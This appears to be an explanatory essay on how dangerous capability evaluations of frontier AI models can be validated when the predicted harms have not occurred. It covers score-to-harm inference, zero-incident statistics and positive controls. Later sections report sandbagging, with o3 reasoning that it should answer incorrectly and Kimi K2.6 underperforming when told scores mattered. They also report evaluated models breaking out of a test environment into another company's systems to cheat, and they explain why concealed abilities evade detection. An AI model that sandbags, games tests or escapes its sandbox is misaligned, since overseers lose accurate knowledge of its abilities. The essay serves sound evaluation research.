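# Validating dangerous capability evaluations when the harms they predict have not occurred

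## What these evaluations predict and why the prediction is hard to check

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The main harms are attacks with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and people losing control of an AI system. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the rules that now call for risk assessments of the most advanced models, and adds that these rules largely do not specify the method.

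A developer that finds a high level of dangerous capability in an evaluation may add safeguards, restrict access or postpone a release. That decision relies on a prediction, rarely stated, that the model would make some grave harm more likely without those measures.

### Two tests and the decisions that followed

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, with images, about practical work in a virology laboratory. SecureBio, which builds biosecurity tests for AI models, focused it on methods that are used in ordinary research but could also help someone make a weapon, and left out overtly hazardous material. When SecureBio gave the test to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 52.0 per cent, higher than any human expert who had taken it. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a score of 58 per cent, compared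 with an expert average of 22.1 per cent.

Anthropic weighs such results against a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's or regulator's rules require stronger safeguards. Its threshold for known weapons, CB-1, covers a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The virology score was one of several inputs. For instance, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Anthropic concluded that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 meets the CB-1 threshold, and treated the model as if it did. The general public therefore gets a version with filters on high-risk biology, and only vetted users get the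 less restricted one. For a second threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and the rare specialists they would require, Anthropic reached a rule-out, meaning it found that the model is below the threshold.

In the cyber case, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level for its coming model Astra. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and tested the model further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether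 a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 flaws that had become known more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions outside the benchmarks, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI then placed the model at the Critical level, delayed parts of its development and release, and limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The model went on general release two days later with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

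Each company acted while still unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI tightened its security controls, and Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had built for an earlier model. Neither had seen the harm its threshold covers.

### From a score to a harm

The prediction behind such a decision runs through a chain of inference:

test score → underlying ability → uplift to a person → an attempt → a successful attempt → harm

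A score can overstate or understate a model's ability. Scores run too high if the model has seen the questions in training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a growing concern for benchmarks generally. They run too low if the model refuses to answer, since a total score doesn't distinguish refusals from failures, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from a version of the model without the usual safety training. Tests of refusal are a separate family. One of them, *BioTIER* (2026), measures whether a model responds to a request and provides little information about what the model knows. Scores also run too low when testers do too little to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an old example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited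 5 per cent of the flaws of one type in a cyber benchmark. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could retry. They conclude that a success sets a lower bound on ability but a failure sets no upper bound. Even the lower bound strictly holds only for tasks like those in the test, and attackers' tasks may differ.

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. It depends on the person as much as on the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares an actor's resources to a ladder and the point at which a harm becomes feasible to a gate. AI can add rungs such as information, code or troubleshooting, but not a stock of materials, and a novice, a trained specialist and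 a state programme start from very different heights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that states may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but that a modest gain for a well-equipped team could matter more in absolute terms. A single uplift figure for a model therefore means little unless it is tied to a particular kind of actor.

The remaining steps lie mostly outside the model. Someone has to want to do harm and try; the attempt has to get past failed experiments, software patches or the police; and the damage depends on the target. A crude formula helps to keep these apart. If *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *p* the chance that one succeeds and *s* the average damage from a success, the expected harm per year is

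*H* = *N* × *p* × *s*.

A capability evaluation mainly informs the estimate of *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and only for one kind of attacker. If an AI model doubles *p* while the number of attempts and the damage per success stay the same, expected harm doubles, unless nobody tries, in which case it stays at zero. But the other two terms may well change too. In the models of AI-enabled cyberattack that Jackson and colleagues describe, AI can change the number of attackers and how often they attack, as well as their success rate and the damage they cause.

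Test formats differ in how far along the chain they let anyone look.

| Format | What testers observe | What they still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model's answers | Whether it can do the work, whether it helps anyone, and all that follows |
| Agent task | The model carrying out a step with software tools | Whether the success carries over to real targets or materials |
| Expert red teaming | Specialists' ratings of the model's help with a harmful plan | Whether the plan would work, and whether novices would get the same help |
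| Uplift trial | People's performance with the model and without it | Whether the participants resemble real attackers, whether anyone tries, and with what result |

Agent tasks can resemble the harm they are meant to predict more closely in some fields than in others. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of agent tasks in biology, follows the principle that each task should match a step on a pathway to harm, so that together the tasks support an estimate for the whole pathway. But the tasks take place on a computer, while a biological weapon has to be physically made. The gap between test and harm was much smaller in the cyber tests of Astra, because the software and its two unreported flaws were real. When a model can act alone, an agent task also directly tests the system that would cause the harm, with no human user in between.

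Uplift trials also differ in what they measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) defines "real uplift" as an AI system bringing an untrained person to the point of performing a complex technical task competently, and distinguishes this from a gain in knowledge. The distinction matters because the two measures can give different results. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, and then a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) estimates that such trials take months, while new models arrive week to week, which partly explains why evaluators rely so heavily on question sets and agent tasks.

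### Measuring the ability, and knowing what the ability does

In psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities with tests, the criterion is the real outcome that a test is supposed to predict. For a university entrance exam, it might be the grades that students later earn. For the CB-1 threshold, it is a catastrophic attack by people with basic training who would have failed without the model.

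Criterion validity is how well test scores agree with or predict the criterion. A university can measure it for its entrance exam by comparing the scores of each year's entrants with their later grades.

Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability it is named after. That ability, such as practical skill in virology, is called the construct, and researchers can observe it only through performance. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, states that a higher score justifies concluding that a model is more capable only if the score reflects a real construct that drives the answers to individual questions. Researchers can look for signs of such a construct in the answers, without waiting for any harm.

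Discussions of these tests often conflate whether a test measures the ability with whether the ability leads to harm. The two questions require different evidence, and answering one does not answer the other.

SecureBio's test of evading DNA synthesis screening, which Anthropic runs on its models, asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders and still assemble into a working virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the marking criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic intends to drop the test from its future system cards because the automatic marking can pass designs that would not work biologically and fail some that might. Neither a low score nor a high one is therefore strong evidence of whether a model has the skill, regardless of how dangerous the skill is.

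The Virology Capabilities Test is better placed to measure the capability it targets, but no closer to showing that the capability predicts harm. Even if it measured laboratory know-how perfectly, Jackson and colleagues would call that know-how a source of risk rather than a risk, because harm also depends on who uses it and against what defences. Figures collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) show how wide the gap between know-how and risk can be in biology. The uplift in information is large, and tests of it have reached their ceiling. The uplift in design work is substantial and still rising, but the uplift across the full chain of operations is low and uncertain.

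Saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them, can also be mistaken for evidence of real-world risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that the public biology benchmarks saturate rapidly, "with uncertain implications for biorisk". In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed benchmark results using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. Many tasks were no longer informative, but recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". These gains show that models have become more capable at the tasks, but the tasks' relevance to real attacks is still an assumption.

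### Retrospective validation and why it is missing

The usual way to settle the second question is retrospective validation, which means testing a model's predictions against observed outcomes. Jackson and colleagues use floods as their example: an insurer can check an actuarial model of flood risk against flood records. Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 houses a 1 per cent chance of flooding in any year. Over twenty years the records should show about 2,000 floodings, and the houses that the model rates as riskier should have flooded more often than the rest. If the count comes out at 6,000, the model is probably wrong. (Only probably, because neighbouring houses flood together and a few bad years can distort the total.)

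For catastrophic AI risk, there is no record of outcomes to check predictions against. Jackson and colleagues write that the events have not occurred and that the near misses that might serve in their place are poorly documented. They are discussing risk models, which are structured estimates of how likely and how severe a harm is, built from the steps that lead to it. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without checking it against outcomes, yet the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. Much the same argument applies to evaluations, because a developer that acts on a test score is also relying on a risk model, usually an unwritten one.

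Waiting will not by itself solve this problem. The university in the earlier example sees grades only for the applicants it admitted, so it never learns how the others would have done. Similarly, a developer that finds a dangerous level of ability adds safeguards. If no attack follows, that is equally consistent with the test having overstated the danger and with the safeguards having worked. The comparison group, attacks carried out without the help of advanced AI, is also disappearing. Jackson and colleagues point out that such attacks will become harder to identify as AI spreads into ordinary operations, so estimates of what AI adds may soon have no reliable baseline outside experiments.

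The 22 experts whose workshop informed *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* did not resolve the dilemma, but they thought parts of a risk model could be checked even when the whole could not, for example by comparing one of its estimates with the result of a randomised trial. Jackson and colleagues also require only enough information for reasonable decisions under uncertainty, rather than perfect prediction. Both points seem right. The dilemma applies fully to the chain from score to catastrophe taken as a single prediction, but much less to the early links, which researchers can observe whenever they choose to fund the work.

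### What has happened so far

California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. By that or any similar threshold, the three main domains have rather different records.

AI has not enabled any known biological catastrophe, and the possible precursors are hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether these cases were attempts to develop weapons, and because Anthropic blocked them, nobody will learn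 where they would have led.

Real cyber incidents involving AI have occurred, but so far none has been catastrophic. Ortutay reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, that the same Anthropic disclosures covered cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Such incidents can be counted, but the available data are poor. Jackson and colleagues note that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, and that estimates of damage differ widely between sources.

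Researchers disagree about the evidence for loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The researchers examined 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to it, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-copy to other machines. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. This verdict does not mean that the risk is small. The two available studies of self-copying had conflicting results.

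That review covers systems only up to mid-2025, a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. Musheno calls the break-in an early example of dangerous capabilities and loss of control compounding each other, but whether it involved loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI failed to predict or steer what its models did. However, Uuk and colleagues concentrate on systems that seek power and resist correction, and by OpenAI's preliminary account, these models took information that helped them cheat on a test. Better experiments may not settle the matter either. None of the 19 studies scored high on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible study could, because a realistic enough test would run the risk it was meant to measure.

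## What zero incidents and zero test successes can show

No known catastrophe has resulted from an AI model's help, and developers sometimes report that a model failed every attempt at a dangerous task. Both facts are evidence of safety, and simple statistics can show how strong that evidence is. The evidence is usually weaker than it seems, and it depends on assumptions that often fail for AI models.

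### No incidents in *T* years

Suppose that catastrophes of some kind occur at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is e⁻ʳᵀ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with an empty record, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *r*:

e⁻ʳᵀ = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

If no catastrophe has occurred in *T* years, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is 3/*T* a year, because at any higher rate the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would have been above 95 per cent. Eighteen months without a catastrophe therefore excludes only rates above about two a year. Ten years without one would exclude rates above 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years, and it would take 300 years to exclude rates above one a century.

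Drug researchers use the same arithmetic with patients in place of years. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its frequency is 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical trials, pairs this formula with two questions: how thoroughly did the researchers look, and how many patients did they follow for how long? *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the bound can make an unseen side effect seem more common than it is. Likewise, 3/*T* is an upper limit, not an estimate. Eighteen months without a catastrophe put the limit at two a year but don't make that rate likely, and most people would use other evidence to reject it as absurd.

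Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program, such as an aircraft's flight control software, that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. An observer who began with no opinion about its failure rate should give a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) that it will run for a further time *t* without failing. The chance of another *t*₀ without failure is therefore 50 per cent. After 18 months without failure, the chance of ten more years is 13 per cent.

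People know more about AI risk than the formula assumes. Littlewood and Strigini used it to show how much of an engineer's confidence has to come from outside the test or operating record. Civil aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. An observer relying on experience alone would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to reach a median time to failure of a billion hours. An engineer who wants a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the median is a million hours before the test begins.

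### Why exposure does not accumulate

The bound of 3/*T* holds only if the rate stays constant throughout *T*. An aircraft fleet at least accumulates its hours on one design, but developers replace AI models within months, and the replacement differs in the property at issue. For a model released four months ago, *T* is a third of a year and the bound is nine catastrophes a year, however long its predecessors ran without incident.

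Littlewood and Strigini asked whether a maker's history of successful products is good evidence that its next one will succeed. If all *n* earlier products succeeded, and each product independently has the same unknown chance of success, an observer with no prior opinion about that chance should give the next one a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten AI models without a catastrophe, the eleventh would still have a 1 in 12 chance of causing one. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this formula was probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way and nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. The assumption that each product has the same chance of success is even harder to defend for successive AI models, since developers train each one to be more capable than the last.

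Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how far an old system's record can support its successor. In their simplest case, the old system is known to fail on a fraction *p* of the demands made on it, and an assessor is confident to degree *c* that the new system is no worse. The worst value compatible with those beliefs for the new system's expected failure probability is

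1 − *c*(1 − *p*).

If the old system fails once in a thousand demands and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse, the new system's chance of failing on a demand could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the assessor's remaining doubt, so a longer record for the old system would hardly change it. For a dangerous capability evaluation, "no worse" means no more useful to an attacker, and a developer can seldom assume that about a more capable model.

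Even much smaller changes can greatly reduce how much earlier evidence counts. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90 per cent confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones.

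Releasing a system in stages helps somewhat. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small early deployment limits the risk while its safe operation provides evidence to support a larger one. AI developers also stage their releases, but they usually start with vetted users, so an early absence of incidents is weak evidence about what the people excluded by vetting would do.

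### Four explanations of a clean record

Since the break-in at Hugging Face, the record of cyber incidents is no longer empty. No catastrophe has been recorded, and there are at least four possible reasons for this, which imply quite different futures.

| Explanation | What would end the quiet | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | A more capable model, or a better way of using this one | Capability tests |
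| Nobody has seriously tried | A capable person or group with a motive | Police and intelligence work, misuse reports |
| Safeguards stopped the attempts | Weaker safeguards, or theft of the model | Logs of blocked requests, attacks on the safeguards by testers |
| It happened, but nobody noticed or traced it to AI | Nothing, because there was no quiet | Forensic investigation |

The record can do little to separate these possibilities, as an extension of the previous section's formula shows. The yearly rate of *recorded* catastrophes is *N* × *p* × *d*, where *N* is the yearly number of attempts, *p* is their chance of success, and *d* is the chance that investigators notice the event and trace it to AI. Suppose someone attempts a biological attack once every five years, a model gives each attempt a 20 per cent chance of success, and investigators miss nothing. The rate is then 0.04 a year,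 so the chance of 18 months without a recorded catastrophe is 94 per cent. If the model gave no help and every attempt failed, that chance would be 100 per cent. Eighteen clean months therefore hardly distinguish a harmless model from one that gives every attacker a 20 per cent chance of success.

A record of no incidents is more informative when attempts are frequent. If a thousand groups a year tried to cause a catastrophe by hacking, 18 months without a success would put *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, below about 0.2 per cent, provided investigators could recognize a success. But *d*, the chance that they would recognize one, is weak here because public trackers seldom record AI's role.

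### How acting on a test removes its outcome

Safeguards complicate the record further because developers apply them to the models that a test has flagged as dangerous.

Suppose that five of twenty models would each lead to a catastrophe if released without safeguards. A test flags ten of the twenty, including four of the dangerous five. The test is useful, because 40 per cent of the flagged models are dangerous, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Developers then add safeguards to the flagged models, which prevent three of the four catastrophes. One catastrophe occurs among the ten flagged models and one among the ten cleared models, so the test appears to have no predictive value. If the safeguards had prevented all four, the only catastrophe would have come from a cleared model, and the flagged models would have appeared safer than the cleared ones.

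Events after a model's release can expose only one of the two possible errors. If a test clears a model that later enables an attack, investigators may discover the mistake. If a test flags a harmless model, nobody learns of the mistake, because nobody releases the model without safeguards to see what happens. Mythos 5.1 under the CB-1 threshold and Astra under OpenAI's Critical level were both flagged, so of the decisions described in the previous section, events could contradict only Anthropic's rule-out for novel weapons.

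Developers could measure how well safeguards prevent catastrophes by randomly choosing which flagged models to release with safeguards and which without, then comparing the number of catastrophes in each group. Nobody could justify that experiment, so the size of the effect can only be estimated. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, add that evaluators have no track record of forecasting what future models can do, and may not have enough generations of models to build one before dangerous models arrive.

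### No successes in *n* trials

Test runs avoid some of these problems. Evaluators choose how many to do, see every result, and can test the model without safeguards.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a negative finding as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator first chooses a success rate *p*₀ that would be worrying, then assumes that the model succeeds at least that often. Because the evaluator may reject this assumption only if results as poor as those observed would be very unlikely under it, the burden of proof is on the claim that the capability is absent.

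With no successes at all the calculation is short. A model with success rate *p*₀ fails *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, an evaluator needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1,

which means 299 trials without a success. If the model succeeds once, the requirement rises to 473 trials.

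*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the same quantities for public safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly count harmful answers rather than successes at dangerous tasks, but the arithmetic is the same. The last column below uses 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Rate to exclude | Trials needed with no success | Chance of no success in 520 trials if the model is at this rate |
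|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 items, so none could exclude a rate of 0.1 per cent. Kaur nevertheless argues against dismissing benchmarks. If the rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, 520 clean trials shift the odds towards the lower figure by a factor of about 14. The factor falls to 1.3 if the choice is between 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent. For rates below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by a factor of two, and Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

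A model can fail such a test by chance even if its true success rate is well below the 1 per cent limit. At a true rate of 0.1 per cent, it has about a one in four chance of at least one success in 299 trials. To reduce this risk, evaluators can run more trials and allow a few successes. They can also check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that this needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

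Testing for several abilities further raises the number of clean trials needed. If an evaluator tests ten abilities and accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly clearing the model on each, the risk of at least one wrong clearance can be far higher. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by ten, and each ability then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. This strict correction makes safety harder to establish, because Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start from the assumption that the model is dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends lenient corrections for uplift trials, which start from the assumption that the model makes no difference. A strict correction in those trials would make it harder to establish that the model is dangerous.

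Applying the method to published evaluations showed that several widely cited negative findings came from too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

### Dependent trials, unrepresentative tasks and repeated attempts

The figure of 299 holds only if the trials are independent. Benchmarks often include many questions written from one template, and a model that fails one of them tends to fail the others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 questions per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 trials then provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 3.4 per cent.

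Expert red teaming is an extreme case. By Kaur's count, a specialist who tries a hundred approaches, choosing each based on the last, has run only one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch. Kaur thinks miscounting these trials is the most likely way for evaluators to make their results look better than they are.

Running more trials does not reduce the problem of unrepresentative tasks. A test with no successes bounds the success rate only for tasks like those tested, unless the evaluator can argue for a link to other tasks. When Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real conversations between users and chatbots, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the conversations. However, most of those users were not attackers, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attack attempts. Barnett and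 Thiergart state that a negative result can be extended to a dangerous task only if success at the test task is *necessary* for success at the dangerous one. A model's failure at the tested step gives no protection if an attacker can reach the same end without that step.

Attackers can also retry. If a model succeeds in 1 per cent of independent attempts, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 299 has a 95 per cent chance. An evaluation of 299 trials without a success therefore rules out only success rates so high that an attacker would be almost sure to succeed within 299 attempts. Keeping the chance of any success below 5 per cent over 1,000 attempts requires a success rate below about 0.005 per cent per attempt, and showing that takes about 58,400 trials without a success.

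How much repeated attempts help an attacker depends on the time and materials each one takes and on whether the attacker can recognize a success. Retrying takes little effort in hacking, where software can often check automatically whether an attack worked. In a laboratory, each attempt uses up materials and weeks of work, and a novice may not be able to tell a success from a failure. Attempts are also not always independent, because a model that fails for lack of some piece of knowledge may fail the same way a thousand times.

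When a model never completes a task, evaluators can sometimes learn more by breaking the task into smaller steps and estimating the success rate for each, as *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests. If a task has five independent steps and a model completes each one 20% of the time, it would complete the whole task about once in 3,000 attempts. Evaluators could estimate that rate from a few dozen trials per step, whereas 299 trials of the whole task would very probably produce no successes.

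### Whether the test could have come out positive

All these calculations assume that the test lets a capable model succeed at its true rate. If the test environment lacks a tool that the task requires, a capable model will fail all 299 trials, and the formula will still give a success rate below 1 per cent.

Drug trials have the same problem. Suppose a company compares a new antidepressant with an established one and finds no difference. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, because the patients were only mildly ill or did not take their pills. Regulators call a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one its assay sensitivity. Researchers usually demonstrate it by adding a third group that receives a placebo. If the established drug, which has worked in earlier trials, does no better than the placebo, then this trial could not have detected a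 working drug, and its result is weak evidence about whether the new one works.

In such a trial the established drug is a positive control, a case known to have the property tested for. The equivalent in AI is a model known to have the dangerous ability, given the same test with the same effort. Kaur shows how to use such a control to weigh a negative result. Suppose a procedure detects the ability in 90 per cent of models that have it and falsely reports it in 10 per cent of those that don't. One negative result then multiplies the odds that the ability is absent by nine. If the false alarm rate is 85 per cent, the same result multiplies them by only 1.5. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but that almost none publish how often their procedures succeed on them.

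Ordinary defects can make a test insensitive. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases that scores alone would not have revealed by reading step-by-step records of what agents did during tests. In some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10 per cent. In cyber tests, agents kept improving as evaluators let them process more text, over several orders of magnitude, so evaluators could easily mistake the effect of a low limit for a lack of ability. In the paper's own case study of an airline customer service benchmark, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate the best agents' reliability by nearly 50 per cent.

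Test insensitivity matters most at the highest levels of ability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which evaluators lack good tests for those levels, so their chance of detecting a danger drops to 10 per cent. Once a simulated AI system reaches those levels, estimates of its ability quickly fall behind its true ability.

### Models that hide an ability until prompted

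Few models have a dangerous ability that everyone agrees on, so researchers make positive controls by hiding a harmless ability in a model. They train the model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Its performance with the password proves that the ability is there, and testers without the password try to recover the ability by other means.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower field than the test. When testers had no demonstrations but could judge answers, rewarding good ones during training also worked in many cases, though less reliably.

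In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder version at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic. They use "sandbagging" for a model concealing what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and gave the honest ones odd habits, such as double negatives, to confuse investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

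In the same study, training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement was a poor sign of deliberate underperformance, but the method is still useful to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. It needs a correct demonstration of the task being tested. Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models were not underperforming, did not help, although the earlier work had succeeded with demonstrations from a restricted field. One plausible reason for the difference is that Taylor's models already did well on the other tasks, so training on those gave them nothing to correct.

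Even training a model on demonstrations can fail to recover a hidden ability, depending on how the ability was hidden. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared recovery methods on small Mistral models. On one password-locked model, five worked examples in the prompt brought accuracy to 58 per cent, while retraining the whole model reached an average of 28 per cent, with wide variation between runs. The order reversed on a version altered by circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, where the five examples reached 27 per cent and retraining 58 per cent. Adding random noise to the model, which other researchers had used to expose hidden abilities, recovered little from the password-locked model and nothing from the circuit-broken one. An evaluator who relied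 on any one of these standard methods would have badly underestimated at least one of the two models.

The controls are also open to doubt. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to. All their final models also derived from a single original, and the tests had clear right answers. Success on such controls shows that a procedure can overcome one kind of concealment, which is more than most published evaluations show.

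### When a model recognizes the test

Some models underperform without being trained to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. It also includes reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 speculates that it is being tested. In a trace quoted by Kirgis and colleagues, o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would be penalized, so it should deliberately answer incorrectly.

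A more recent experiment, *Propensities Please* (2026), measured how common this can be. Researchers gave the model Kimi K2.6 ordinary questions, some with a note that the task stood in for dangerous capabilities and that a high score would count as evidence that the model could sabotage research. Kimi underperformed on 43 per cent of the questions with the note and on none of the others. After the researchers trained it on invented documents in which the test was real and high scores would be penalized, the figure rose to 96 per cent.

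Evaluators do not normally attach such notes, so the 43 per cent figure is not an estimate of what happens in a real evaluation. But a capable model may infer much the same thing from the content of a question about handling viruses. If the model then fails on purpose, the same choice determines the result of every later trial, so 3,000 failures provide little more information than the first. Positive controls also become less useful because, as Kaur notes, a detection rate measured on a cooperative reference model will be too high for a model that has recognized the test.

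Deliberate failure might leave traces in the answers. Forensic psychologists have long used multiple-choice tests to catch people who feign memory loss. Someone who knows nothing will get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 10 would occur by luck less than once in a thousand tests, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, which the check cannot catch. It would also miss a model that imitates a weaker one, as the hardest models to detect in the auditing game had been trained to do.

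How much this undermines a rule-out depends on the threat. When the concern is misuse, evaluators only have to find the capabilities that attackers could find, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle. Evaluators can retrain the model and test versions without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. When the concern is a model acting on its own, evaluators have to find what it can do on its own initiative. That may include skills no human has, and nobody can write demonstrations of those to train the model on.

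## Construct validity: evidence from the tests themselves

A test can draw out everything a model can do and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s with tests of traits such as anxiety, because they had no agreed measure of the trait to compare scores with. Instead, they worked out what else should be true if a test measured the trait, then checked whether it was. Evaluators can check a virology or hacking test the same way, without waiting for an attack.

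### A network of predictions

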